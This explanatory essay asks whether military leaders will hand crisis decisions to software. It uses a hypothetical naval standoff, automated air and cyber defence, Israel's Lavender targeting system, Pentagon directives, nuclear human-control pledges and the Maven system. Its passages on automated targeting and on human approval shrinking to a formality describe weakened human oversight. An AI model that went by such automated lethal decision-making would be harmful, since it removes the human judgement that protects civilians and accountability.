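# Will military leaders cede crisis decisions to machines?

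## What would it mean to cede a crisis decision to a machine?

Armed forces use software to gather information in a crisis, interpret it and, increasingly, draft responses, but people still mostly choose which response to make. Officers, engineers and political scientists disagree about whether that will last, and they do not always mean the same thing by ceding a decision. A head of government who lets a computer launch missiles has plainly ceded the decision, but one who approves every recommendation the computer makes may have ceded it too.

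A crisis, for this purpose, is a confrontation between states with a serious risk of war, high stakes and limited time to decide. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a data set of such confrontations (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. By this definition, leaders who believe a false alarm are in a real crisis, so software that shapes their beliefs can help start one before anyone has asked it for advice.

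### A missile track at 03:40

Suppose two navies have faced each other for nine days around a disputed reef. At 03:40 a patrol aircraft's radar picks up an object flying low towards a destroyer. It is 40 kilometres from the ship and travelling at 250 metres a second, so the crew has 160 seconds before it arrives. The object could be an anti-ship missile, a stray drone, or a decoy meant to show how the ship reacts.

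The crew has to collect the sensor data, which software merges from ship and aircraft into one track. To interpret the track, software compares the object's speed and height with a library of known weapons and estimates, for example, an 80 per cent chance that it is a missile. The crew then has to propose responses, such as shooting the object down, jamming its guidance, or hailing the other fleet and waiting. Someone has to choose one, and the ship has to carry it out. If the choice is to shoot, a computer aims and times the interceptor because of the speeds involved, whoever gave the order.

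These five steps (collect, interpret, propose, choose and execute) adapt a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who argued that designers can automate four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. "Decision and action selection" covers both proposing options and choosing one. Separating the two is useful because a machine can propose options for a person to choose from, and much of the argument about crises is over how meaningful that person's choice is.

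If the object were shot down, leaders in the capital might then have six hours to decide whether to bomb the coastal battery that seems to have launched it. They would go through the same five steps with more people, more sensors and much more to lose.

A decision-support system is software that collects or interprets information, or proposes actions, and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. Its most developed proposals are courses of action, which are detailed options for what forces should do, from which a commander chooses. "Bomb the battery" is not detailed enough to be one. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how the US Army makes a course of action. The commander supplies a map sketch and a short statement of who attacks where and why, usually in at least three versions. A staff of three or four then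 spends two to eight hours turning each version into detailed tasks with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses, and playing it out against the enemy's likely responses. The commander compares the results and chooses one.

### Four degrees of ceding

A leader can give a machine more or less of this. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Degree | In the standoff | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
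| The machine informs | Software reports a probable missile. The captain thinks of the responses and picks one. | In the loop |
| The machine proposes | Software recommends an interceptor and ranks two alternatives. The captain picks. | In the loop |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | Software starts the launch sequence. The captain has 20 seconds to stop it. | On the loop |
| The machine acts under prior authority | The captain set the defences to automatic at dusk. They fire at anything that fits the settings. | Out of the loop |

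A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can stop an action under way, and a person out of the loop does neither. The phrases come from the debate about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official American definitions. A human is in the loop when the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, on the loop when operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and out of the loop when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. These definitions fit one weapon and one target, but in a crisis the same leader may be in the loop for bombing the battery and out of the loop for the shot that came before.

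The boundary between human and machine control also shifts. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would take the human from in the loop to on the loop.

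Delegation means giving a subordinate or a machine authority to act without a fresh decision by the leader. Strictly speaking, delegation to software therefore begins when the software acts unless a person vetoes it. Delegation itself is not new, since a captain who may fire in self-defence without calling the capital holds authority granted beforehand. A machine with the same authority differs because it applies the conditions as written, at its own speed, and may have no way to detect that the situation is not the one their author had in mind.

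People on both sides of the dispute conflate these arrangements, and an argument that is sound for one can be irrelevant to another. Evidence on how well machines detect and interpret an attack is relevant to letting them inform leaders, and tests of machine-written plans are relevant to letting them propose actions. Speed and broken communications are reasons to let software act unless vetoed, or under prior authority, because neither arrangement requires waiting for an order. The idea that a leader might deter an enemy by giving up the choice in advance applies only to prior authority. Leaders' reluctance to be held responsible for a war started by a machine weighs against any arrangement in which the machine acts. The worry that human approval has become a formality applies to informing and proposing, where a person must still approve any action. Governments' promises to keep a human in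 the loop for nuclear use don't rule out letting machines inform or propose.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Effective control is the actual power to determine the outcome. A leader can lose effective control while still holding formal authority.

In the capital, at 05:30 on the same morning, the defence minister brings the prime minister three courses of action, all drafted by software from one reading of the radar track: strike the battery, strike the battery and its radar, or strike both and the nearest airfield. The prime minister can refuse all three, but nobody has worked out a fourth, such as demanding an explanation through a neutral embassy. The software estimates a 70 per cent chance of a second launch, which nobody in the room can check. She picks the mildest strike. The decision is legally hers, but much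 of it was settled earlier by whoever built the software, chose its data and specified what sort of option it should look for.

An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that decisions are outputs of a process, so people can cede control by changing the process well before the moment of choice. Its best example, which doesn't involve AI, comes from US Army doctrine. Before an operation, staffs identify "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to face a particular choice, and draw up a matrix that matches the available responses to the events that should trigger them. During the operation, someone compares incoming reports with the matrix. If software does the comparing, it determines when the commander learns that a decision point has arrived, and the matrix has already narrowed the commander's options.

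In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) extend this worry to heads of government. They argue that leaders deciding on nuclear use could remain formally in the loop while their role shrinks to endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor effectively audit. Experiments can test how often people defer in this way, and the rate depends on the task and on who is deciding.

The four degrees therefore do not measure control. A captain who spent an hour writing narrow conditions for automatic fire, and who understands how the system applies them, may control the outcome more than a captain who has 20 seconds to read and approve a recommendation. But the first captain has no say at the moment of firing, and so cannot correct for anything he or she failed to foresee when writing the conditions.

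### Who decides what

In the standoff, the duty officer decides whether to wake the captain about the track and, if the rules allow and time is short, whether to fire in self-defence. The theatre commander, who runs all the forces in the region, decides where the ships go, how many aircraft to put up, and how to carry out a strike on the battery if the government orders one. The head of government decides whether to order the strike, with whatever consent the constitution requires from cabinet or parliament. The decision to use nuclear weapons can rest with one person, as in the United States, where the president alone has authority to order it.

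Erskine and Miller distinguish AI on the battlefield, where it helps to select and engage targets, from AI in the war room, where leaders decide whether to fight. They see two ways AI could enter that decision. Decision-support systems can inform the deliberations of people who still make the final choice, or automated self-defence can start the fighting without any deliberation. The second possibility blurs the chain of authority from duty officer to prime minister. They cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which underwater drones escalate a conflict unintentionally, partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot. A government that meant only to delegate the defence of a vessel would then have delegated the decision to start a war.

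A choice to use force in a crisis is political as well as military. Officers can estimate whether a strike would silence the battery and how many aircraft they would lose. Their estimate does not settle how much the country should risk for a reef, whether its allies would stand by it, or what a show of restraint would be worth in the next dispute. Better data also cannot remove all doubt about the other side. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can fully eliminate.

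Citizens and other governments also expect a state to justify going to war, generally in terms of international law and norms. Erskine and Miller point out that this scrutiny can come years later, as it did with Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A prime minister who bombed the battery because of that 70 per cent would need to explain where the number came from.

### Planning aids before and after language models

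The American military has wanted computers in command posts since at least the 1960s, but for decades its planning aids left the central idea of a plan to people. Kott and colleagues describe one such aid, CADET (the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), which the US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded from 1996 to do the staff's part of planning. An officer entered the commander's sketch as some 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and the program expanded it into as many as 500 detailed actions, including enemy reactions and friendly counter-moves, in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Review and editing took another 5 to 30 minutes. Kott and colleagues asked nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, to grade plans without knowing which had come from the program. On a ten-point scale, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' 4.4. The scores varied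 by about two points either way and the judges had only 20 packages to grade, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of a point, but CADET clearly saved time. Its designers acknowledged that it had little ability to devise a strategy and relied on its user for one.

Deep Green, which DARPA launched in 2007, left even more of the inventing to people. Colonel John Surdu, who managed it, explained in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* that officers would generate the options and make the decisions, while software explored how the options might play out. One component was to turn a commander's freehand drawing and speech into a plan, another to simulate many futures from the plans of all sides, and a third to track the real battle, update the odds of each future and warn the staff when a bad one was becoming likely. DARPA wanted the system to analyse three options for each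 side in under 30 minutes at first, and in three minutes by the end of the programme. It wrote in the solicitation, which Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* reproduces at length, that leaders from the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". It still planned to fund a few modest efforts at generating them, beginning with software that would make "clever mutations" of the human options.

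Language models took over the part that CADET's designers had left to the commander, supplying the idea for a plan and leaving the human to edit it. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a US Army Research Laboratory project, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of the forces on each side. Within seconds the model returned several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and an order for every unit. The commander could request changes in plain English, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, and have an approved plan in a few minutes. The trial was modest, set in an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II against an opponent that mostly held fixed positions, and the model is long out of date.

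The newer systems can also be used for much more than battle plans. Moving CADET to a new field meant rewriting its knowledge base, but a language model will take on almost any typed question, including the ones a prime minister asks at 05:30 about what the other side intends. Companies advertise this breadth. Erskine and Miller note that Scale AI promoted its Defense Llama for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities". CSET warns that a flexible system without a well-defined use can confuse its operators and invite misuse, and that a language model can present wrong information with confidence or fabricate a justification for it.

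## What do machines already decide, and what have governments reserved for people?

Armed forces let machines act alone against incoming missiles and network intruders, and let them propose targets on land for officers to approve. If the captain at the reef had set the ship's defences to automatic at dusk, software could have shot down the approaching object at 03:40 without further approval, and no American rule on autonomous weapons would have forbidden it. No government has announced that it would let software decide whether to bomb the coastal battery afterwards.

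### Air defence at sea and on land

Navies automated missile defence because crews can have too little time to respond. Because of the earth's curve, a radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, the missile arrives in just under two minutes. A supersonic missile at 800 metres a second takes 35 seconds, and an attacker may fire several at once from different directions.

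American cruisers and destroyers use Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radars to its weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first American policy on autonomous weapons, describes its modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). The crew instructs Aegis through "doctrine statements", rules written beforehand. Each statement describes a type of contact (by its speed, height, direction, and whether it answers a friendly identification signal) and specifies how the ship should respond. In the manual and semi-automatic modes, a person must act before the ship fires a missile. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at any contact that fits an active statement unless the crew stops it.

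The captain decides which statements are active and can make them narrow. One might cover only fast, low objects coming from the direction of the enemy fleet, leaving the crew to handle everything else. A key in the control room cuts the firing circuit. So the same ship can switch within a few minutes from a system that proposes actions to one that acts unless someone vetoes it. If the captain is asleep when the missile appears, his or her part in the decision ended when the statement was activated.

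Many warships also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends against missiles in the last kilometre or two of their approach. In automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them. A subsonic missile crosses 1.5 kilometres in six seconds, which is too little time for the crew to discuss whether to fire.

On land, the American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless the operator intervenes. Armies have wanted the automatic mode chiefly for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion. The regional air defence commander sets a "weapons control status" for the battery's crew. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at what they have identified as hostile,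 and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. The commander, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, therefore strongly influences how dangerous the automatic mode is to a stray aircraft. The head of government normally has no influence on this beyond approving the rules of engagement.

Some tanks carry smaller systems that work on the same principle. Israel's Trophy, once the crew has turned it on, detects an incoming rocket and fires at it in a fraction of a second. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can select and engage targets while a person supervises, so this kind of delegation is neither new nor limited to the great powers.

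### Automated cyber defence

Network defence is faster still, and commanders give it much less attention. Software checks incoming traffic for signs of known attacks and for departures from the network's normal behaviour. When it finds either, it can drop the traffic, lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network. An administrator chooses beforehand whether the software should block or only raise an alarm. Administrators of large networks routinely let it block, because there are too many attempted attacks for people to judge each one.

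A counterattack, unlike a block, reaches into somebody else's network. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from America's National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that would stop foreign attacks automatically and could also hit back without a person involved. He objected that attackers route their traffic through computers in third countries, so the program might retaliate against a bystander. The agency did not confirm his account, and nobody outside it knows whether such a program ever ran. But his objection is a good one, because software can recognise an attack without knowing who launched it.

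Even defensive software can do a lot of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries. The cause was a programming error, not a misjudged attack, but it shows how far a mistake can spread when the same software has deep access to millions of machines. During a standoff, a similar fault might cut a fleet off from its capital, and officers on both sides would have to guess whether an enemy had caused it.

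### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's targeting software differs from both because a person formally approves its output. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that another system, Lavender, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the software was trained on data about known militants and searched for features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with one or changing phones often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it added names to the list, which held about 37,000 at its peak.

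Such systems appeal to armies because they produce more targets. Aviv Kochavi, Israel's former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

Israel's army and Abraham's sources disagree about how much people checked each target. The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. They said some officers then spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its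 procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

These accounts could both be true, because an army can order an independent examination while its officers, under pressure for more targets, perform one in 20 seconds. At that rate, one officer working eight hours a day could clear 37,000 names in under four weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, 3,700 names were wrong. Neither anonymous testimony nor a description of procedures can establish how common the 20-second check was. The best evidence would be logs showing how long each review took and how many names officers rejected, but the army has not published any.

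Whichever account is closer to the truth, people made several of the choices that mattered most. According to Abraham's sources, commanders decided to target junior militants in large numbers and allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each militant. The software multiplied the effect of those choices by supplying names faster than analysts ever had.

### What the delegated cases have in common

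A common explanation is that armed forces delegate decisions to machines when there are only seconds or minutes to act, the purpose is defensive, an error would do limited damage, and people have written the rules beforehand. Air and network defence mostly fit this description. One counterexample is Harpy, an Israeli drone dating from around 1990, which flies over an area for hours looking for radar signals and dives on a source without a person approving the strike.

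| System | Time to act | Purpose | Cost of an error | Rules set beforehand | Last human act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and land air defence, in automatic mode | Seconds to minutes | Defensive | Usually a wasted interceptor, sometimes an aircraft and everyone aboard | Doctrine statements, control status | Activating the mode |
| Network defence | Under a second to minutes | Defensive | Usually a lost connection, occasionally a wide outage | Signatures and blocking rules | Configuring the software |
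| Harpy | Hours | Offensive | The wrong radar and its crew | Search area and type of signal | Launching the drone |
| Gospel and Lavender | Hours to days | Offensive | The deaths of people wrongly listed, and of those near them | Cut-off scores, limits on civilian deaths | Approving each target |

Every row includes rules set beforehand, so these rules do not explain why a machine fires in three cases and only recommends in the fourth. A defensive purpose is common but not necessary, since Harpy lacks one. "Limited damage" is somewhat optimistic. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, although in that case the crew chose to fire.

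How easily a designer can describe the target may matter as much as the factors usually listed. An incoming missile, a known piece of malicious code and an air-defence radar each have a recognisable signature and few innocent lookalikes. A militant in a city doesn't, and neither does a government that is about to attack. Recognising such a government is the sort of judgement a crisis demands.

The decision to bomb the battery at the reef therefore looks quite unlike the delegated cases. The prime minister has six hours, the act is offensive, a mistake could start a war, and nobody could write a rule in advance for judging what the other side meant. Nuclear retaliation is a better test of whether a shortage of time is enough to bring about delegation, because a leader who believes missiles are on their way may have only minutes, and staffs have prepared the responses long in advance. If it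 were enough, nuclear states would probably have automated this decision by now. None is known to have done so completely, though the Soviet Perimeter system did so in part. The most likely reason is the harm an error could do, but the evidence is limited because only nine states have nuclear weapons and much about their systems is secret.

The line between what machines decide and what people decide can also move. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered preparations for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army's follow-up guidance calls for a list of systems to be fielded faster, by fiscal 2028. The list includes "autonomous fires" ("fires" is the army's term for artillery and missiles). The command remains a proposal, and a Senate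 bill that would create a similar one has not become law. If the plans go ahead, a smaller share of the decisions delegated to machines will be defensive.

### American rules on weapons

The United States has the most detailed public rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The U.S. Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did, and a captain who writes careful conditions for automatic fire can satisfy it.

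Its main control is a review by senior officials. A small group, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it and again before fielding it. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems, such as Aegis and Patriot, that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not have covered MonsterMind.

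The exemption that matters most for crises covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Software may find and rank possible targets, point them out to the operator and choose when to fire, as long as the operator makes the selection. An American equivalent of Lavender could therefore avoid the senior review, even if its operators took only 20 seconds to select each target.

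On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. This is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research centre. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he worried a hurried update would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks.

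Others want the update for clarity. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that officials and critics routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and calls for tighter definitions. CSIS would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. The definition would then cover software that finds and recommends targets. Whether this led to stricter control would depend on what the new rules required.

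Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but these requirements do not give Congress a veto.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 leans towards more autonomy. It describes a shift to machines that initiate actions and, according to NDTV, suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Asked about the text, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two accounts may both be accurate, since the official was describing present policy and the doctrine describes a possible future.

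Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave a similar assurance during the 2026 war with Iran, while his forces were using AI to sort through intelligence. He said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. That does not cover where the list of targets came from or how long anyone spent on it. The Israeli army has given essentially the same assurance about Lavender.

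Anthropic, a private company that supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, has also tried to set limits. In early 2026 it refused to drop contract terms that barred the models' use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and held that the law and its own policies, not a supplier, should determine how it fights. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) carried the headline "US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic" around 1 October. The disputed terms would have kept Claude from firing a weapon without a person, but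 they did not stop it from analysing a crisis or drafting possible responses.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more definite about nuclear use, though their promises differ in wording and so in what they rule out.

The American law is section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Under its central sentence, which the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in how weapons work, how crews confirm that an order is genuine, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is one that somebody has to take, so the section is incompatible with a machine that launches unless someone vetoes the launch.

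The law is still weak. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* records that the law's title begins with "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a nonbinding opinion. The sentence about policy is somewhat stronger, but it uses "should" and sets no penalty. It also protects only the execution of a president's decision, not the way the president reaches it.

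On 16 November 2024, a few weeks before Biden signed the act, he and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This differs slightly from section 1638 of the act, which concerns what happens after that decision, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two as the same policy. Neither leader defined "human control", and a government could argue that a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system had already made the decision. The statement is not a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It still matters because it was the first such affirmation the two countries made together, at a time when they agreed on little else about nuclear arms.

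Britain and France have promised more. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites their long-standing policy of keeping human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" covers the warnings and assessments a leader relies on before making a choice. Britain also said in its 2022 defence AI strategy that humans would keep political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems contained.

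The United States used to say the same. It adopted that wording with the other two in 2022, and in its nuclear review that year the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. In February 2023 the State Department put a similar clause into a draft declaration on military AI that it hoped many countries would endorse. By November the clause was gone. The wording that China accepted in Lima a year later covers only the decision itself, perhaps because a narrower promise was easier to agree on.

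Russia has made no comparable commitment about AI. Under its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The doctrine doesn't address software, and Moscow has not promised to keep machines from making this decision, though a reader could infer that they may not. India has moved closer to a commitment. Its delegate, the member of parliament Manish Tewari, told a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. He called this a principle that India espouses.

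### Votes at the United Nations

Non-nuclear states have tried to turn these separate statements into a common rule. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

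Britain and France voted against a resolution that cites their own policy with approval. Their promise covered only the actions critical to a decision, while the resolution covers whole systems, from the early-warning satellite to the radio that carries the order. It also calls on them to tell other governments, as far as security allows, how they put their policies into practice. A vote against it is therefore better evidence that nuclear states do not want the rest of the world to supervise their command systems than that they want to automate a launch.

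The Assembly can't bind its members with such a resolution, even when it "demands" something. It put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session, but there is no clear record of a second vote by early December.

Broader proposals have had mixed results. A companion resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, opposed by Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, but it committed governments to little beyond informal discussions in Geneva. In November 2026, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to hold more talks, without settling whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

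On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. They warned specifically about AI in both early warning and command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### What reaches the person deciding

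Suppose an American satellite detects a bright flare over an enemy's missile fields. Software combines the signal with radar data and intelligence reports, and estimates a 90 per cent chance of an attack. Other software compares the prepared responses, forecasts the losses from each and recommends one. An officer reads the result to the president, who has ten minutes to decide. The president approves the recommended response, and officers confirm the order and turn their keys.

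The decision satisfies the Lima statement because a human controlled it, in the sense that the president could have said no. It also satisfies section 1638, since people took positive actions to carry out the order. Directive 3000.09 barely applies because the weapons did not select their own targets. The decision might conflict with the Franco-British wording, but only if nobody had properly checked the 90 per cent figure. Even then, a government could answer that the officer who read the figure out was "involved".

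The people who shaped the American rule meant to allow some uses of AI. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while a person gives the final authorisation. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, took the same position in October 2024, when he said AI should help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. There is a respectable case for allowing AI in early warning, because better software might catch a false alarm that a tired crew would miss.

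However, the arrangement depends on the software being good and on someone checking it, and US guidance on both is weak. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. But an official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that a memo is not an instruction. In October 2026 the office reported on 10 AI projects out of more than 300, some of which identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. However, four of the 10 officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once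 it was in use.

Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts it authorised in 2023 in the division that helps teach its staff about the tenets.

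## Can machines read a crisis better than people?

Reading a crisis covers the first two of the five steps, collecting information and working out what it means. One argument for giving this work to machines is that software can take in satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and news from hundreds of sources at once. It also doesn't get tired or frightened, so it works as well on the ninth night of a standoff as on the first. Leaders, by contrast, are likely to be at their worst in a crisis, when they sleep little and have the most to lose.

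The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders misread their rivals in consistent ways. They fit new information to what they already believe, so a government that expects aggression will find it in ambiguous moves. They tend to overestimate how centralised and deliberate the other side is, and treat accidents as part of a plan. They also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, and so take a rival's defensive preparations as proof of hostility. At the reef, a prime minister prone to these errors would assume that the enemy's president had ordered the launch at 03:40, even though a nervous battery commander might have fired without orders.

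Advisers can make this worse. The psychologist Irving Janis studied American fiascos such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and concluded in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups under stress start to value agreement over accuracy. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and everyone takes the silence for consent. But Janis also found that many of the same people did much better in the Cuban missile crisis a year later, after President Kennedy encouraged them to disagree and sometimes left the room so that they would. A well-run government can therefore reduce groupthink without software.

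The *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 is probably the best single case for trusting the machine. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call this algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and a crew under extreme stress rejected the output. This may give Aegis slightly too much credit, since classifying the contact was largely the crew's job, but the crew did misreport what the system had correctly measured.

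### How Maven combines intelligence

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main software for combining intelligence and choosing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir builds most of the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that analysts used to consult many separate systems with incompatible formats, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Maven puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and it now uses more.

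Computer-vision software then searches the images for objects that resemble military equipment and draws a yellow box around each. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. A user can select one of these objects as a target, compare nearby aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack from the same screen, and watch the result. Users can also ask questions about the data in plain English through language models, so far Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles American satellite intelligence, said language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends.

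Most of the proven benefit is saved labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. There is also far more data than people could examine unaided. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

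The best-known measure of the saving in staff comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in American history. That is roughly a hundredfold reduction, but it compares exercises with a real war and leaves out the staff of the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about what to hit or leave alone, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared the work equally.

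The comparison concerns efficiency, and there is less public evidence on accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's algorithms identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the corps' human analysts. The software has improved a lot since, so those figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today. A more lasting problem is that its performance depends on conditions. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In a standoff, a crew may not have time to notice such a fault or be able to reach a developer.

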